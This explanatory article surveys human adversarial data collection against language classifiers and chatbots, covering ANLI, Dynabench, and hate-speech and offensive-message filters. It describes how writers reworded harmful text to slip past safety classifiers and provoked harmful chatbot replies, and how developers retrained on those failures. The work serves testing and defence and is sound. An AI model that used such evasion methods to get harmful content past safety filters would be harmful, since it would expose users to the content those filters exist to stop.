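# Tool-assisted human adversaries: collecting a model's failures and training on them

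## Why people are asked to make a model fail

In adversarial data collection with a model in the loop, people try to make a machine-learning model fail in order to find its mistakes. A writer composes an input, the model answers at once, and the writer revises the input until the model gets it wrong. Other people then check that the mistake is real, and developers use the confirmed examples to test the model, retrain it, or both. Researchers have applied the method mostly to programs that process text, such as those that flag hate speech, judge whether a film review is favourable, or answer questions about a passage. In some projects, software also helps the writers, for example by highlighting the words that most affect the model's answer.

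People are asked to make a model fail because a model can score well on ordinary test data and still fail on inputs that such data rarely contain. Developers usually draw the training and test examples from the same source. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is a problem for rare phenomena. Training reduces the average error over all examples, and a rare phenomenon contributes almost nothing to that average, so training does little to improve how the model handles it. The model's failures on it then barely lower its score on a test set from the same source. For example, words like "not" are infrequent enough that a model can ignore them with little effect on its training score. People who speak the language handle such cases easily, so they are well placed to find inputs that the model gets wrong.

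### The basic terms

A website that publishes children's stories might filter submissions with a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "harmful" and "safe". The classifier gives each text a *score* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that are more likely to be harmful. "The dragon bit off his arm" might get 0.97. The site rejects any text that scores above a *threshold*. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects the dragon sentence and publishes a text that scores 0.3. With a lower threshold, it rejects more harmful texts but also more safe ones.

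A *false negative* is a harmful text that the filter accepts. "After the saw slipped, he could only count to nine on his fingers" might score 0.04, because no single word in it is violent. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the filter accepts.

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to cause a mistake. The saw sentence is one if a writer produced it by rewording "He cut off his finger" until the score dropped below the threshold, and if a second person agrees that it still describes an injury. *Adversarial training* means training the model on such examples. In this case, the developers add the saw sentence to the training data with the label "harmful" and train the model again.

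Much of the research concerns a different task, *natural language inference* (NLI). The model reads a context and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels for the relation between them. If the context is "The shop closes at six on Sundays", then "Nobody can buy bread there at seven on a Sunday" follows from it (entailment), "The shop stays open all Sunday night" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The shop has two floors" does neither (neutral).

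### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose that the story filter misses 1 harmful text in 10,000, and that 1 in every 50 texts sent to the site is harmful. The developers want to see ten misses, so that they can study what went wrong. If they read texts at random, the expected bill is

10 misses × 10,000 harmful texts per miss × 50 texts per harmful text = 5,000,000 texts.

Reading five million texts at half a minute each would take more than 41,000 hours, or about twenty years for one full-time employee. Those texts would contain about ten misses on average, so to have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, the developers would need nearly eight million texts. Misses this rare still matter, because a site that receives five million texts a day would publish about ten harmful ones each day.

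Now suppose a writer who can see the score needs an hour to produce one harmful text that the filter accepts. Finding ten misses then takes ten hours, plus a few minutes of checking. That time depends on how fast a person can think of a bad case, and no longer on how rare such cases are in the site's traffic.

In practice, people who try to make a model fail can find failures much faster than random sampling does. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had people label 100,033 randomly drawn story excerpts. Of these, 2,447 described an injury, and the classifier missed two, or about one miss for every 50,000 excerpts. Writers without special tools needed 20 minutes on average to make the same classifier fail.

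Searching for failures does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. A random sample can estimate this because it contains each kind of text in proportion to how often it occurs. A writer trying to make the filter fail concentrates on its weak points. Ten misses in ten hours could therefore come from a filter that misses 1 harmful text in 10,000 or, if the writer has found a good trick, from one that misses 1 in a million. However, the estimate from a random sample holds only for the source of that sample. Ettinger and colleagues remark that some users will try to break any released system for fun, and those users do not write ordinary inputs.

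Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on inputs where the classifier's score is close to the threshold. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates this with cat photographs, where a person looks only at the pictures whose scores leave it unclear whether they show a cat. This catches "known unknowns", the cases that the score marks as doubtful, but misses "unknown unknowns", where the score is extreme and the answer is wrong.

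### "Beat the Machine" and "Build It Break It"

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a system for finding those confident errors. Its motivating example is a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. If a classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class (the paper prints "95% error rate", but the arithmetic requires 95% accuracy), a reviewer has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as benign, and will also come across some 1,000 false alarms.

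The researchers instead recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. A worker earned one cent for every five web addresses, and up to 50 cents for an address that the classifier got wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained.

The first version worked poorly. Workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict and could not tell whether they were playing well, so the researchers put the model in the loop by making the classifier answer immediately. Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find, but the firm needed harmful pages that it had missed. Some sent random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, the researchers made a separate task for each direction of error and increased the bonus with the classifier's confidence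 in its wrong answer.

In the hate-speech task, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted. Reviewers found errors on 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier had rated the page benign with 100% confidence. The percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success, because workers who see the classifier's answer can drop an unpromising page before submitting it. The 27% leaves out those pages and the time spent on them.

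Ettinger and colleagues organised a related contest for language researchers in 2017, "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", using a format borrowed from computer security. Its main task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. "Builder" teams supplied the systems. "Breaker" teams made slight changes to existing sentences, so that each original and its altered version formed a minimal pair. In the organisers' example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still praise, though a crude system may label it negative because of the word "mad". A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. This strict rule was meant to help diagnose errors, because when only one thing has changed, that change points to the cause.

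Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems. The organisers scored each breaker team by the share of its pairs that broke a system, weighted by that system's ordinary accuracy and averaged over all systems. The two teams that relied on linguistic knowledge scored 31.2 and 28.7. A team that generated its pairs mostly by program, with some human supervision, scored 19.3, and a team that used a neural text generator and picked out the usable sentences by hand scored 7.5. People were better adversaries than software, at least with the software of 2017.

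The contest had two weaknesses. The breakers had seen the systems' outputs on a sample of development data but could not test their sentences on a live model, so they had to guess what would work and could not revise. They also labelled their own sentences, and the organisers later found some of those labels questionable and recommended an outside check. Live feedback and independent checking became standard in the larger projects that followed.

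### Harder tests and better training data

Neither of these early projects retrained the systems after people made them fail. When developers do retrain a system, the collected examples have two uses, and examples that work well for one may work poorly for the other.

Used as a test, the examples can expose a gap that ordinary data hide. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best NLI models of the time scored over 90% on two standard datasets but no more than 50% on the later parts of an adversarial one. The low figure needs careful reading, because a model scores zero on any test made up only of items it got wrong, however able it is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) extends this argument to any model sufficiently similar to the one in the loop, and concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of capability. *What Will it Take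 to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) likewise objects that adversarial test sets guarantee poor results while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. These objections are right about the percentages, but they don't apply to individual failures. If independent readers agree that the saw sentence describes an injury and the filter accepts it, the filter has a fault.

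Whether the failures people find make good training material depends on whether they belong to a pattern. The model may fail on thousands of roundabout descriptions of an injury like the saw sentence, in which case training on a few hundred of them could help with the rest. But the saw sentence may be an isolated failure, and then training on it would fix only that one.

Attenberg and colleagues tested this by training a new model to tell the two directions of error apart among the workers' finds. It did well on finds it had not seen in training, so the errors were systematic. But a model trained on the workers' finds was of little use on the errors from the random sample, and vice versa. They also warned that overloading a training set with a model's worst mistakes can ruin learning, much as a few outliers distort a fitted line, although boosting, which gives extra weight to the current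 model's errors, benefits from something similar.

Ten years later Kiela and colleagues still separated the two uses, calling a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation but less clearly so for training. One of their reasons is "Beat the AI", a 2020 question-answering study by Max Bartolo and colleagues. In that study, models trained only on adversarial questions became less accurate on ordinary ones, but models trained on a mixture of both did not.

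### Why the writers got tools

The best-known projects date from 2019 onwards. Emily Dinan and colleagues asked people to get offensive messages past a classifier, then retrained it on the ones that got through. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) ran three rounds of collection and retraining on the inference task. Dynabench turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks. In bot-adversarial dialogue, people chatted with a bot and tried to draw offensive replies out of it. Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attacked and retrained their filter for descriptions of injury. The basic procedure is still in use. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) gave participants ten attempts at rewording a statement and showed them, after each attempt, whether the model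 labelled it truthful or deceptive and with what confidence.

As the models improved, the writers' work became harder. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, nearly one example in five was a confirmed model error, but in the later rounds fewer than one in ten were. Kiela and colleagues note that in "Beat the AI", too, each valid example took longer to write when the model in the loop was stronger. Ziegler and colleagues observe that this was manageable in most earlier projects because the tasks were hard enough that unaided writers still found failures easily. Detecting injuries is a simpler task, and their writers began to struggle after the first adversarial training. Slow writers make each training example more expensive. When a writer finds few or no failures, it is also hard to tell whether the model has become reliable or the writer has run out of ideas.

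One approach is to show the writer more than the model's verdict. Vandenhof and Law, in *Contradict the Machine*, approximated a model's high-confidence predictions with simple decision rules, showed the rules to crowd workers, and challenged them to find cases that contradict the rules. The Redwood team highlighted the words that most influenced the score and offered a ranked list of replacements for any word the writer clicked.

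Replacing human writers entirely is hard. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that researchers consider automatic attack generators too limited in creativity and coverage to do without people. Ziegler and colleagues tried to have a language model write the attacks, but no program could reliably judge whether a text described an injury. They reasoned that any program that could judge this better than their classifier would itself be a better classifier.

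## Running the collection loop: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) collected examples from writers whose only help was the model's own answers. It therefore shows how quickly unaided writers found failures in the models of 2019, and how much a model gained from training on those failures. Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would last, because GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, had become too easy within a year. Their solution was to have people write a new set of hard examples against a model whenever it caught up with the previous set.

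### One round, step by step

Each round starts with a model that already does well on the task. In round 1, the researchers used BERT-Large, a Google language model that they had trained on SNLI and MNLI. These are the two standard NLI datasets, with 943,000 training examples in total. Crowd workers wrote both without a model in the loop.

A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a short passage and a target label, and has to write a hypothesis that fits the label but the model will get wrong. In round 2, one worker received a Wikipedia passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was "contradiction", which the instructions phrased as "definitely incorrect". The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

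The worker saw the probability the model gave each of the three labels, and so could tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Here the model predicted entailment, so the worker had succeeded. If it had predicted contradiction, the worker would have written another hypothesis for the same passage and label, continuing until the model erred or the worker reached the limit of five tries in round 1 or ten in later rounds.

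After fooling the model, the writer explained why it might have gone wrong. Two other people then labelled the pair. If both chose the writer's label, the pair counted as a verified error. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. The melee example needed a third verifier because the first chose contradiction and the second chose neutral; the third chose contradiction. Two verifiers could also overrule the writer by agreeing on another label, and the researchers then used the pair only for training. They discarded pairs on which the verifiers could not agree.

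At the end of the round, the researchers set aside a development set for choosing settings and a test set for the final measurement, both containing only verified errors. The training set also includes the hypotheses that the model classified correctly, which nobody checked. The published rates imply that only about 10,000 of ANLI's 162,865 training examples, or 6%, are verified errors. The researchers then trained a new model on the old and new data together and began the next round against it.

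Workers earned a bonus only for hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check. A bonus for every disagreement with the model would have rewarded careless or dishonest labels, because an accurate model's prediction will differ from a wrong label. In round 1, the model's prediction differed from the writer's label on 29.68% of hypotheses, but verifiers confirmed a model error on only 18.33%. In round 2, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%. Verifiers therefore rejected 38% of the apparent errors in round 1 and 51% in round 2. As a model improves, a growing share of its apparent errors are mistakes by the writer or cases on which people disagree.

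For round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT from Facebook. They trained several copies from different random starting points (an *ensemble*) and picked one at random to answer each try, so that a worker could not keep exploiting a quirk of one copy. This made the feedback noisier, since two tries in a row might go to different copies. But the copies turned out to share many weaknesses. The models scored 19.3% in round 2 and 20.4% in round 3 on the test sets that workers wrote against them, well below the 33% that guessing would give.

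A model can also learn the habits of individual writers. To guard against this, the researchers used some workers' examples only in the test set. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored about the same on these workers' examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training, it scored 49.7% on these workers' examples and 53.7% on the whole set. The gap appears only after training, which suggests that the model picked up some of the regular writers' habits, though Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

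### How hard the writers had to work

Over the three rounds, the workers produced about 19,000, 47,000 and 103,000 examples.

| Round | Model in the loop | Passages | Verified error rate | Mean tries | Mean seconds per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | RoBERTa ensemble, retrained | Several sources | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 |
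| 3, Wikipedia part | RoBERTa ensemble, retrained | Wikipedia | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 |

Too much else changed between the first two rounds to credit the fall from 18% to 8% to adversarial training. The second model had a better architecture and additional non-adversarial training data, as well as the round 1 examples. Workers also had ten tries instead of five, so they kept going on hard passages they would previously have abandoned, which lowers the success rate per hypothesis.

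Round 3 as a whole is not comparable with round 2 either, because the researchers added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Every ANLI passage the model had trained on came from Wikipedia, so the new sources probably gave writers new ways to fool it. The model's error rate rose slightly even though it had trained on more data, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.92%.

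That last comparison is the cleanest, since both rounds used RoBERTa ensembles and the main addition was the large batch of adversarial training data from round 2. The new data made the model somewhat harder to fool. The verified error rate fell by about a seventh, and writers needed one more try on average. The time per verified example hardly changed, with the mean falling from 355 to 337 seconds and the median staying at about 189.

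The times probably leave out much of the work that produced no verified error. In round 1, the verified error rate of 18.33% means one verified error for every 5.5 hypotheses, but the mean number of tries was only 3.4. In round 2, there was one for every 12.4 hypotheses, and the mean was 6.4 tries. If each try took about equally long, the writing time per verified error was closer to 5 minutes in round 1 and 11 minutes in round 2, excluding the verifiers' time. These higher, rough estimates are better for comparing the rounds with projects that divide all working time by the number of successes.

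### What the training achieved

Trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the round 1 test set, 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3. Adding ANLI and FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, raised these scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Adding FEVER alone raised the round 1 score to 54.0% and made almost no difference to the others, so ANLI accounted for about 20 points of the gain on round 1 and 22 to 25 points on the later rounds. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed the same, while BERT lost up to about a point on MNLI.

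These gains do not show whether training on one round's failures protects a model against the next round's. BERT's results are more useful here than RoBERTa's, because BERT was in the loop only in round 1 and nobody chose the later examples for fooling it. When the researchers added the round 1 data to its training, BERT's score rose from 28.9% to 32.6% on the round 2 test, but only from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3. Adding the round 2 data raised the round 2 score to 45.2%, but the round 3 score only to 33.4%, which is chance. The round 3 score rose to 46.1% once the model had trained on round 3 data. The failures within a round evidently shared something a model could learn, but little of it carried over to the next round's examples. The new kinds of passage in round 3 may partly explain this.

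Adding ANLI to the training data also gives a model more examples, which could itself raise accuracy. To control for this, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI data with an equal number of ANLI examples. In the larger of two such comparisons, accuracy on the ANLI development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% for round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% for round 3. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by a tenth of a point at most. They conclude that adversarial data are more efficient than ordinary data, but this result shows an advantage only on adversarial tests. In a further comparison of equal amounts, verified errors were much more useful for training than unverified examples, which left the model at chance in the later rounds.

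Adversarial NLI also reports results for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data with the passages removed. Without the passage, a model can't tell whether a hypothesis follows from it, so any accuracy above chance has to come from cues in the hypothesis itself. People may, for example, use more negations when they write contradictions. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three test sets. The full model scored 24 points higher on round 1, but only 2.6 points higher on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3. Most of what RoBERTa gained on the later rounds could, in principle, have come from learning how the workers phrased their hypotheses.

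Nie and colleagues instead think the later tests are so hard that even the best models cannot beat a guess based on the hypothesis. Their evidence is a RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI, which scored about 86% on MNLI. BERT did equally well after training on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI. A model clearly learns something about inference from the ANLI data, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether that produced the gains on rounds 2 and 3.

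Other researchers' tests for specific weaknesses give some independent evidence. Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on questions that require reasoning with numbers, and by four to five points on pairs with antonyms. Accuracy changed by less than a point on negation, misspelling and misleading word overlap.

The large gain on numbers fits what the workers had written. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguistics expert spent several hundred hours recording the kind of reasoning each of the 3,200 development examples required. A second expert coded 200 of them and agreed on the broad categories 92% of the time. The first expert disagreed with the official label on only 2 to 3% of examples. In round 1, 40.8% of the examples depended on numbers, often dates or ages, compared with 38.5% in round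 2 and 20.3% in round 3.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round 2 occurred because the model learned to handle numbers and the writers moved on to other tricks. Their breakdown by source suggests that the larger drop in round 3 came from a change in the mix of passages. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the examples on Wikipedia passages, whose opening lines tend to be full of dates, and in 3.5% of those on fiction. These figures imply that about 40% of the Wikipedia examples in round 3 still involved numbers. Workers found fewer failures on Wikipedia by then, but the mix of failures had not changed, and they could still use numbers to fool the model after two rounds of training on numerical examples.

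### Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench so that other tasks could go through the same cycle. Researchers supply a model and a set of passages. The writers can be volunteers, specialists or crowd workers, and a separate tool connects the crowd workers to the site. Writers see the model's probabilities immediately and can also ask to see which words influenced its answer.

Dynabench's four tasks were natural language inference (NLI), question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The NLI task started from the three ANLI rounds and added a fourth, with two different architectures in the loop instead of copies of one. In question answering, the model answers by selecting a span of a passage. Sentiment analysis covered positive, negative and neutral texts. For hate speech detection, the organisers hired and trained analysts. The sentiment team had some writers compose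 sentences from scratch and others edit a sentence from a real review. Editing worked better, because the writers changed the sentences substantially and the results were more varied.

The verified error rates were 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues take the high rates to mean that these tasks are far from solved, and they warn against comparing one task with another. The NLI rate is also hard to reconcile with ANLI's overall verified error rate of 9.52%, because almost all of the 170,294 NLI examples come from ANLI. Even if the models had got every one of the thousand or so newer examples wrong, the combined rate would be about 10%. Kiela and colleagues do not explain the difference, and 9.52% is the safer figure.

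Kiela and colleagues address several objections, including cost. The datasets' creators told them that writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. If the ANLI figure is an average over all its examples, each verified error cost about $10. Kiela and colleagues argue that a test that stays hard for longer may be good value even at twice the price, though they admit that each round will cost more than the last as models become harder to fool.

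Another worry is that writers will fixate on the latest model's weak spot, so that each new model fixes one problem but undoes an earlier fix. The proposed remedy, borrowed from software testing, is to keep the old tests and run every new model on all of them. Examples may also depend too much on the model in the loop, and the proposed remedy for that is to use several architectures at once. ANLI's results give some support to this second worry. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored slightly lower on rounds 2 and 3 than XLNet, which had not been in the loop, although RoBERTa did better on round 1. Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that today's adversarial examples will be useful with future architectures.

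They also accept that the texts may be unnatural, and recommend mixing them with ordinary data in both training and testing. Later experiments compared adversarial and ordinary data under controlled conditions. Text generation is the problem they leave most open. The software can check a classifier's answer against the label, but a summary or a reply has no single right answer, so the software cannot immediately show the writer whether the model has failed. They suggest asking the writer whether the output is good enough.

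### Crowd workers or linguists

Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to find model errors at a much higher rate than crowd workers. In 2022, a workshop on this kind of data collection used Dynabench for a contest in which each team had to write 100 questions against a strong question-answering model. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, describe their attempt in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022).

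Dynabench counted 47 of their 100 questions as successes. The trio attributed two of these to their own mistakes, which left 45, but they thought the software had missed another ten real errors because it accepted the model's answer if enough of its words overlapped with theirs. For example, one question asked what a film producer was working on. The model answered with the title of a film, but the correct answer was a sequel to that film, and the software scored the two as equivalent. The trio also exploited the overlap rule by asking for the "full" location of a story, since the model tended to give short answers.

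The linguists' 45% success rate is higher than the 33.74% that Dynabench reports for question answering, but this does not clearly show that expertise helped. Nobody had yet verified the 45% figure, the model was newer, and the team skipped passages that looked too difficult without counting them. A linguist working alone spent 25 minutes and 37 seconds per success. Two working together spent 46 minutes of combined time per success, and three spent more than an hour. ANLI's crowd workers needed only minutes, although on a different task and against weaker models.

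The comparison mainly shows that an error rate is a poor measure of effort. A writer who thinks for half an hour before each submission can have an excellent success rate and still find few failures in a day. Because no group of crowd workers faced the same model, we can't tell whether linguists are better at this or only more patient. Practice seemed to help, since the success rate of the linguists working alone rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three, though the numbers are small. The linguists thought familiarity with the subject helped too. All four questions on science passages worked, compared with 8 of 23 on sport.

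Romero Diaz and colleagues found the model extremely hard to fool. Many of the questions that did fool it had such contorted grammar that no ordinary user would ask them. They doubted that such questions would help in real use, and suggested that the platform also score questions for naturalness.

### ANLI after the language models grew

When OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it did little better than chance on ANLI. Developers of large language models then mostly stopped reporting results on NLI tests. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's release paper was the only one for a large language model to include an NLI benchmark. It tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. None exceeded 70% on ANLI's round 3 development set, while the best reached 80 to 90% on some other NLI datasets. These were base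 models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and they did poorly unless the prompt included at least one worked example.

Models can score above 70% on round 3. HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, a leaderboard of published results, lists 74.8% for a version of T5, an older model with only 3 billion parameters. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models of up to 30 billion parameters on the same round. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored 60.0 without worked examples and 66.84 with 24. (These scores are macro-F1, which averages over the three labels and is not quite the same as accuracy.) All these models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how those systems would score.

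Old test sets can also leak into new models' training data. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) notes that researchers have found ANLI examples in such data and that contamination cannot be ruled out. To check for an effect, Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and compared their scores with and without the overlapping examples. Nearly every ANLI example overlapped with the training data to some degree, probably because the passages come from public sources, but the overlap did not appear to raise the scores.

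The original findings still hold for small models. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports on a model with 0.8 billion parameters that takes as input a graph of the statements in a text instead of the text itself. After training on SNLI, it scored 89.2% on that dataset and 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on the three ANLI rounds. Further training on ANLI raised the ANLI scores to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%, close to RoBERTa's results on the later two rounds, but lowered the SNLI score to 78.2%. RoBERTa's SNLI score had no such drop in 2019, probably because it was trained on the old and new data together, whereas this model was trained on one and then the other.

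Test designers have since applied the screening step to much harder material. For Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, specialists wrote questions in their own fields, and a question went on to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. The exam is meant for measurement, so there were no rounds of retraining. As with ANLI, models scored low at release partly because of the screening.

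## Attacking safety classifiers and chatbots

Human testers attack a safety classifier by writing harmful text and trying to get the classifier to accept it as safe. With a chatbot, they try to make it produce something harmful, and their own messages may be innocent.

The choice of target determines what counts as a success and who has to judge it. Software can show a writer immediately whether a message got past a classifier, but a person has to judge a chatbot's reply, often with the earlier conversation in view. In an example from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a person tells a bot that he goes to the park to take people's things when they aren't looking, and the bot replies that this sounds like a lot of fun. The reply contains no offensive word and would be harmless in most other conversations.

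Attacks on a classifier yield training data made up of harmful texts written by people, while attacks on a chatbot yield harmful replies written by a machine, along with the messages that provoked them. A filter for a chatbot's replies has to recognise harmful machine-written text, but most of the early datasets contained only human-written text.

### Offensive messages against a classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked crowd workers to write messages that the classifier would accept but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger online. Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. The researchers labelled messages "offensive" based on the writer's own judgement.

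In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 successful messages and retrained the classifier on them. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. They recorded how both classifiers labelled every attempt, including the failures.

| Round | Mean score out of 5 | Attempts the original classifier accepted | Attempts all classifiers in the loop accepted |
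|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 18.3% |
| Dialogue | 2.89 | 94.5% | 76.8% |

These records allow a more direct comparison than anything in Adversarial NLI, because the original and retrained classifiers faced the same new messages. The original classifier accepted at least as many attempts in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1, so the writers had not become worse at fooling it. Of the attempts that the original accepted, the retrained classifier caught 59% in round 2 and 78% in round 3. A writer needed about 1.3 attempts per success in the first round and 5.5 in the third. Training on a few thousand adversarial messages made this classifier considerably harder to fool, though determined writers still succeeded.

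To test whether ordinary examples would have worked as well, Dinan and colleagues asked other workers to write offensive messages without trying to fool a model. About 18% of these 3,000 messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1 to 3% of the adversarial ones. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, the adversarial messages from round 1 more often used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%).

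The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches (recall) with the share of messages it flags that are offensive (precision). On the round 3 test, a classifier trained on all the ordinary messages scored 13.7 out of 100. One trained on only the first round of adversarial messages, with a third as many new examples, scored 32.1. Neither classifier was used to collect the round 3 messages, so the test was not built from their mistakes. A classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9, but its training data included messages written against the same classifiers as the test messages.

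The classifier got worse on ordinary text, however. On the Wikipedia comments, F1 fell from 83.4 for the original classifier to 78.0 after the third round. Recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the classifier raised many more false alarms. One likely reason is that the writers supplied only difficult offensive messages. The safe examples came from friendly small talk, which gave the classifier little training on harmless messages that look offensive.

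In a further round, workers wrote replies to short extracts from two-person conversations. The context made it easy to be offensive without using offensive words. In one extract, a speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the worker replies about following a dream of not working in one. The best classifier from the earlier rounds had never seen replies in context, and the workers' mean score rose from 1.6 to 2.89.

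The published success rate and mean score for this round are inconsistent. If 76.8% of attempts succeeded and workers had two tries per point, the mean score should have been about 4.7. Both figures still indicate that the dialogue round was easier for workers than round 3. After retraining, a classifier that read only the last message scored 59.0 on the dialogue test, and one that also read the preceding conversation as a separate segment scored 66.4.

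### Hate speech in both directions

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired twenty analysts to try to write hateful messages that a classifier would accept and harmless ones that it would flag. They trained the analysts and paid them £16 an hour over about four months. The analysts wrote 41,255 entries in four rounds, of which 54% were hateful. The first classifier they tried to fool had been trained on 11 public datasets with almost 469,000 entries.

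In round 1 the analysts relied on their own ideas and the classifier's live predictions. For round 2 they received a list of 22 kinds of statement, most chosen because earlier research had found that classifiers handle them badly. In rounds 3 and 4 they studied real hateful posts and adapted what they found. In round 4 each analyst also concentrated on one targeted group.

From round 2 on, half the entries were minimal edits of the other half. The analyst took a finished entry and changed as little as possible to reverse its label. Replacing the group under attack with "the local council", for example, turns hate speech into a complaint about local government. The two versions share most of their words, so a classifier can't tell them apart from those words alone.

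Other analysts checked the labels. After round 1, three to five people reviewed each original entry that had fooled the model, one person reviewed each edit, and an expert settled disputes.

| Round | All entries misclassified | Hateful entries accepted | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

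The overall error rate halved, but the two kinds of error behaved differently. False alarms fell from 65% to 24%. The share of hateful entries that got through fell once, between rounds 1 and 2, and was slightly higher in both later rounds. (The running text of the paper swaps the two kinds of error in places, but only the assignment in its table, used here, fits the overall rates.)

Vidgen and colleagues think the overall rate understates the improvement, because the analysts became more skilled and their material more difficult. But it may overstate the improvement, because the rates for rounds 2 to 4 apparently include the edits, which analysts made without seeing the classifier's answers. Some of the fall after round 1 may therefore have come from adding entries that nobody had tuned against the model.

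The kind of example seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds. On the round 4 test set, the classifier trained on public data scored 60.9 (F1 averaged over the two labels). Adding the round 1 entries left the score at 60.9, adding round 2 raised it to 74.8, and adding round 3 raised it only to 76.0. A classifier trained on round 2 alone scored 74.9. Round 2 introduced the list of weak points and minimal edits. But the test set also contains minimal edits, which favours any classifier trained on them.

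As an outside check, the researchers tested the classifiers on *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 29 tests based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Each test covers a particular way of expressing hate or a harmless kind of statement that resembles it. The first classifier got 60% of the 3,728 cases right. The last got 95% right overall and 93% of the harmless cases. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier and the best system that Röttger and colleagues had tried, got 77% right overall and only 48% of the harmless cases.

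The HateCheck result is good evidence that the classifier no longer had some well-known weaknesses. It is not fully independent, because the list of weak points for round 2 drew on similar research, and Vidgen and colleagues found 21 near-identical entries in the two collections. It is also little evidence of resistance to a live attacker. The classifier that scored 95% on HateCheck was the one analysts tried to fool in round 4, when it missed nearly a third of the hateful entries they wrote.

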